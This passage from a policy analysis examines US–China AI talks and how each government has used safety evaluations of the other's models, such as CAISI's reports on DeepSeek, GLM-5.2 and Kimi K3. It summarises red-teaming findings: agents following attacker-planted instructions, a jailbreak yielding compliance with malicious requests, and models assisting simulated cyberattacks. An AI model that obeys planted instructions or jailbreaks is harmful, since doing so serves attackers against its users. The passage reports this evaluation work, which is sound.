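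These are inferences about motives, and the theater explanation makes them easy to draw because almost any public statement helps someone. Leaders who sincerely wanted an agreement would also advertise their progress. Chan pointed out that even an empty official meeting has a practical benefit, because it gives Chinese officials a "green light from the top" to discuss the subject. An endorsement by Xi may also matter a good deal to Chinese researchers, whereas American researchers rarely need their president's permission to meet foreign colleagues. A statement that looks symbolic in Washington could therefore still have effects in Beijing.

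### Weak agencies or theater?

Asia Society offers a different reason for the thin results. In its analysis, a government that wants an AI agreement to work has to test models, judge the threat to national security, weigh the effects on industry, negotiate with the other country and get a decision from its top leaders. No American agency does all five, and Beijing lacks an evaluator with clear authority. When leaders endorse talks in these conditions, they create "a channel rather than a process", meaning that officials can contact each other but nobody is responsible for carrying out what the leaders agreed.

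The American arrangements this autumn fit that description. Bessent has the president's confidence and leads the talks with China, but the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Asia Society expected his small staff to be stretched. *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, on the day the White House announced the Dialogue, Trump said he planned to appoint someone else as AI czar and create an AI force, but gave no details. CAISI has more experience of testing advanced models than any other civilian office, but no power over their release. It would also be an awkward partner for Chinese officials, because it publishes critical assessments of Chinese models.

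Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition are fundamental, but argues that fragmented agencies also help explain why cooperation may produce little even when leaders support it. This limited claim is plausible but hard to distinguish from the theater explanation, since both predict grand announcements followed by silence. Asia Society also expected the talks to take at least one or two years to produce anything lasting, so a quiet November doesn't count against its argument.

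Promises that need little expertise are the best test of whether theater or lack of capacity explains the record. A government without a good evaluator can still hold a meeting in the month it promised, publish an agenda, name the office that answers the incident line, and write down in one sentence what its leader agreed about military AI. If these things remain undone by the middle of 2027, lack of capacity will be a poor explanation. If the governments do them promptly but the technical exchanges stall, Asia Society's explanation will look much more plausible. So far the evidence leans slightly toward theater, because the Shenzhen understanding was never written down, though two months is a short time to judge the Dialogue.

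Trade offers a rough comparison, because both governments have strong and experienced trade ministries. The leaders agreed this year to create a Board of Trade, which is to arrange lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Trade officials have gone further than AI officials, since they have a dollar figure, categories of goods and a working group on farm products. But in Shenzhen they announced no agreement on the tariff cuts either, and the cuts may be decided at the Miami meeting. Strong agencies therefore seem to make promises more specific without guaranteeing that leaders carry them out. The comparison is rough because tariffs cost identifiable companies money and an exchange of testing advice does not.

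The two explanations are hard to separate because leaders choose how weak their agencies are. A president who wanted a serious technical exchange could give CAISI more money and put it in charge of the talks. The White House instead pushed out CAISI's new director after four days and reportedly stopped the agency's reports. The director had previously worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was quarreling, so domestic politics explains his removal better than a plan to stage a show with China does, though a critic could fairly call these moves proof that nobody at the top wanted results. Neither explanation, in its simple form, accounts for a government that wants the talks to succeed but cares more about winning an argument with an American company.

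China's next steps will be the clearer test of the talks. Asia Society hopes the Dialogue will push Beijing to build a stronger evaluator, and outsiders could see this happen. Beijing might name one institute as the counterpart to the American office, give it authority over companies, and send its staff to the talks instead of diplomats. Building such an institute only to impress Washington would be expensive. If Beijing builds one and the two governments still exchange only general advice a year later, weak agencies will no longer explain the lack of progress.

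## How have governments used tests of each other's models?

Neither government needs the other's consent to test a public model. The United States has tested Chinese models since early 2025 and published many of the results. How officials and politicians used those results is the best available guide to how they would use results from joint tests.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

In September 2025 CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini,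 did similar work for 35 percent less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on its most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

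These findings would be useful to a company choosing a model, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a national victory. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that "American AI dominates", and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His remarks reached the public together with the findings, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself.

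The verdict also depended on which American model CAISI chose for comparison. CAISI's December 2025 assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, included scores for several of the same models on eight tests. DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, beat gpt-oss, the only open American model in the table, on six tests and lost on the two hacking tests. The comparison with gpt-oss matters to a buyer who wants to run a model on its own machines, while the one with GPT-5 matters to a buyer who can pay for a closed model. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" fits only the comparison with GPT-5.

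Political leaders have influenced both what CAISI tests and when its results come out. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, recounts that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that indecision among Commerce Department leaders held up the results for months.

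### Later reports and a calmer tone

CAISI gave Chinese developers more credit in its 2026 reports. In May CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its setup. It also found that V4 cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, so American models had mostly lost the price advantage they held the previous year.

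DeepSeek's own results were more flattering, putting V4 about level with American models that were two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a set of Princeton mathematics contest problems. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Keeping the questions private guards against inflated scores, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking a test written by a government that is competing with the company. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between the two countries while an independent index showed a fairly constant one.

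CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, was the most even-handed report. It called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused to help in ten tests that involved building a working cyberattack, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI printed Z.ai's claims about the model beside its own comments.

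A Chinese evaluator could still object to how CAISI ran the safeguard tests. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without any outside filters, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with their companies' filters on. CAISI disclosed this and warned that Z.ai's own service might have produced different results. The comparison is a fair measure of what a criminal can get from each model, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2, but it is a poor way to judge which company trained its model more carefully.

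In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. In December CAISI had reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English, but its July report on GLM-5.2 had no such section. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for this, as the AI Action Plan required. Politicians of both parties therefore expect CAISI to cover the subject that would be hardest to include in a joint test.

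By then the administration was also controlling what CAISI could publish. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* described the June instruction to stop issuing reports, but CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that Washington silences its testers except when they are testing a rival. A more innocent explanation is that American companies give CAISI confidential access to unreleased models, while testing a public model requires no such confidentiality. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November the office had stopped publishing its research and its officials were informally reporting to the White House.

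### A joint test, but with Britain

The second July assessment comes closest so far to a joint test of a Chinese model. CAISI and the British institute examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks. In one test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

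The two institutes labelled the results preliminary, explained that they had estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, and added no slogans about American dominance. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on that benchmark, while CAISI's own report from the same month had scored it at 21.4 percent. The difference changes no conclusion, but an American and a Chinese team would have to explain such a gap to each other, and would probably attract more suspicion if they could not.

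The findings became part of the political contest even though an ally had co-written them. The former official writing in Just Security wants standing joint assessments with close partners because they would make restrictions on Chinese models "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". He would use test results to decide which Chinese models the Commerce Department should bar American firms from hosting. He also thinks that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to meeting a reasonable standard. His proposal is coherent, but a Chinese official reading it would learn that a joint test can be a step toward a ban.

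His article also shows how findings change as people repeat them. He writes that CAISI has found that Chinese models align more closely with the party in each release, in Mandarin, English and other languages. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which found the model about as censored as an earlier DeepSeek model in Chinese but less censored in English, and only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

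### What Chinese testers do with their results

The Chinese test of 15 open coding models that Loke and Casper mention in The Wire China, apparently CAICT's, served a domestic purpose. The Cyberspace Administration had urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, and the test supported that effort. CAICT anonymizes most results, which keeps a company's rivals from advertising its failures but also keeps customers from avoiding a dangerous model.

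The test included no American models, so it could not support a claim that China's were safer. The closest Chinese parallel to the DeepSeek report concerned a closed American product. Xiao recounts that the China National Vulnerability Database, a state-run register of software flaws, identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. A notice about a flaw is not an evaluation and gives outsiders no scores to check. But as in the American case, an official finding about a rival's product was followed by a restriction on it.

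Beijing responded most sharply in public that summer to American threats, not to CAISI's scores. After Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the Ministry of Commerce criticized such proposals as double standards and "AI hegemonism". This suggests that, in a joint test, Chinese officials may mind a critical score less than the penalty they expect to follow it.

Chinese developers have also published little safety testing that could balance the American reports. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, nine of which appeared at or before launch. Companies may have run tests in private, and the review had no comparable figure for American developers. Publishing can also depend on the state.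 According to Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and says it will release future findings through state databases.

### An exemption and an accusation

In August 2026 the White House told American AI companies that the voluntary testing framework under the June executive order would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Standard.

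The exemption changed less than it seemed to, because a Chinese company was unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to American security agencies, and CAISI could already test any model with public weights. Some American developers may still see it as a favor to Chinese companies, since their own models could face delays. The exemption also shows that Washington handles the two countries' models differently. It reviews American models privately before release and may publish a report on Chinese models afterwards.

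The framework would also be hard to use as a basis for a joint protocol, because it doesn't cover Chinese models and much of it is secret, so a joint test of public models would need its own rules. In November the administration refused to give a nonprofit key documents about the framework, despite having reached an agreement over them after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

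The September accusation that six Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation affects how people would interpret a good score. Lim and Kok reported that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which made the accusation, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six and thought the Chinese government had probably known. China called the charge "groundless". Anthropic had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026).

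Testing a downloaded model is a poor way to settle whether it was copied from an American one. The House committees say that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models, and the evidence for that would be in the American companies' records. But once officials believe that a model is a copy, they can treat a high score as proof of theft. They can also treat a low score as proof that Chinese AI is inferior and weak safeguards as proof that it is dangerous, so it is hard to think of a result that would count in a Chinese model's favor.

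### Would a joint protocol limit the misuse?

A supporter of joint testing can argue that the trouble came from one government controlling the whole process. It chose the models and the questions, decided when to publish, and let a cabinet secretary explain the results. On this view, a Chinese partner would have insisted on comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss and would not have signed a release about adversary AI. The later reports give this argument some support, since they became more careful when CAISI stated its method fully and when it worked with the British. Khanna's letter quoted the Kimi K3 assessment accurately.

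The critic replies that politicians do not need distorted results. In 2025 Lutnick argued that Americans should not rely on Chinese AI because CAISI had found it weak. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee warned against it partly because it had become strong. They cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. NIST also estimated that the model was around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Both warnings may have been right, because a model can be easy to hijack and also good at hacking, but politicians used opposite findings to support the same recommendation.

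The critic seems more right about how politicians would use a joint result, and the supporter about its accuracy. A Chinese co-author would probably make the findings fairer, but also more useful in an argument, because an American official could say that even Beijing's own testers agreed, and a Chinese company could say the same about Washington's. Since a joint protocol cannot stop people from quoting the findings, it should aim to make them harder to misquote.

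Testing one open model from each country would help most. Both teams should run the models without outside filters, so that nobody compares an unfiltered model with a filtered service. Using open models would also avoid a new dispute over copying. Chinese companies have been accused of collecting transcripts like those that tests of a closed American model would produce, whereas a Chinese team can already generate as many answers from gpt-oss as it wants.

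Even then, each side could quote selectively. Suppose that Qwen refuses 80 percent of fraud requests in English and 60 percent in Chinese, while gpt-oss refuses 85 percent in English and 45 percent in Chinese. An American official could accurately cite the English results to call gpt-oss safer, and a Chinese official could do the same for Qwen with the Chinese results. If the teams agreed beforehand to show all four figures on the first page, a journalist could quickly correct either official.

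Agreeing on the report's text beforehand is more complicated. Before they see any scores, the teams can fix the tables, the headings and a statement of what the test leaves out, much as CAISI fixed its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4. They should not leave the conclusions to be negotiated afterwards, because each government would then have a veto and the report would probably contain very little. Ministers could still comment, but in separate statements under their own names. Lutnick could still have commented under this arrangement, but it would have been clearer which words were his.

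The protocol should also set a publication date and let either team publish alone if the other withdraws. Both governments have given reason for this precaution. Commerce Department leaders held back the first DeepSeek results and the White House halted CAISI's reports, while Z.ai moved its findings into state databases. A government that feared an embarrassing result might refuse these terms, but its refusal would at least be informative.

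Publishing disagreements also has a drawback, since either side could easily present them as proof that the other is hiding something. But the two estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 was behind, two months and eight months, were more useful together than either was alone, because readers could see that they came from different tests. A joint report could similarly show why the teams disagree about an answer by printing each team's score and the scoring rule it used.

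CAISI could still test Chinese models by itself. Khanna and the AI Action Plan both call for it to measure censorship, and Chinese institutes are unlikely to join that work. The two governments could agree that separate tests will continue and that neither side will present its own findings as part of the joint result. American officials could then criticize DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen Square and publish a joint fraud test a week later. It is uncertain whether Beijing would accept that, but Congress would not tolerate an exercise that required CAISI to stay quiet about censorship.
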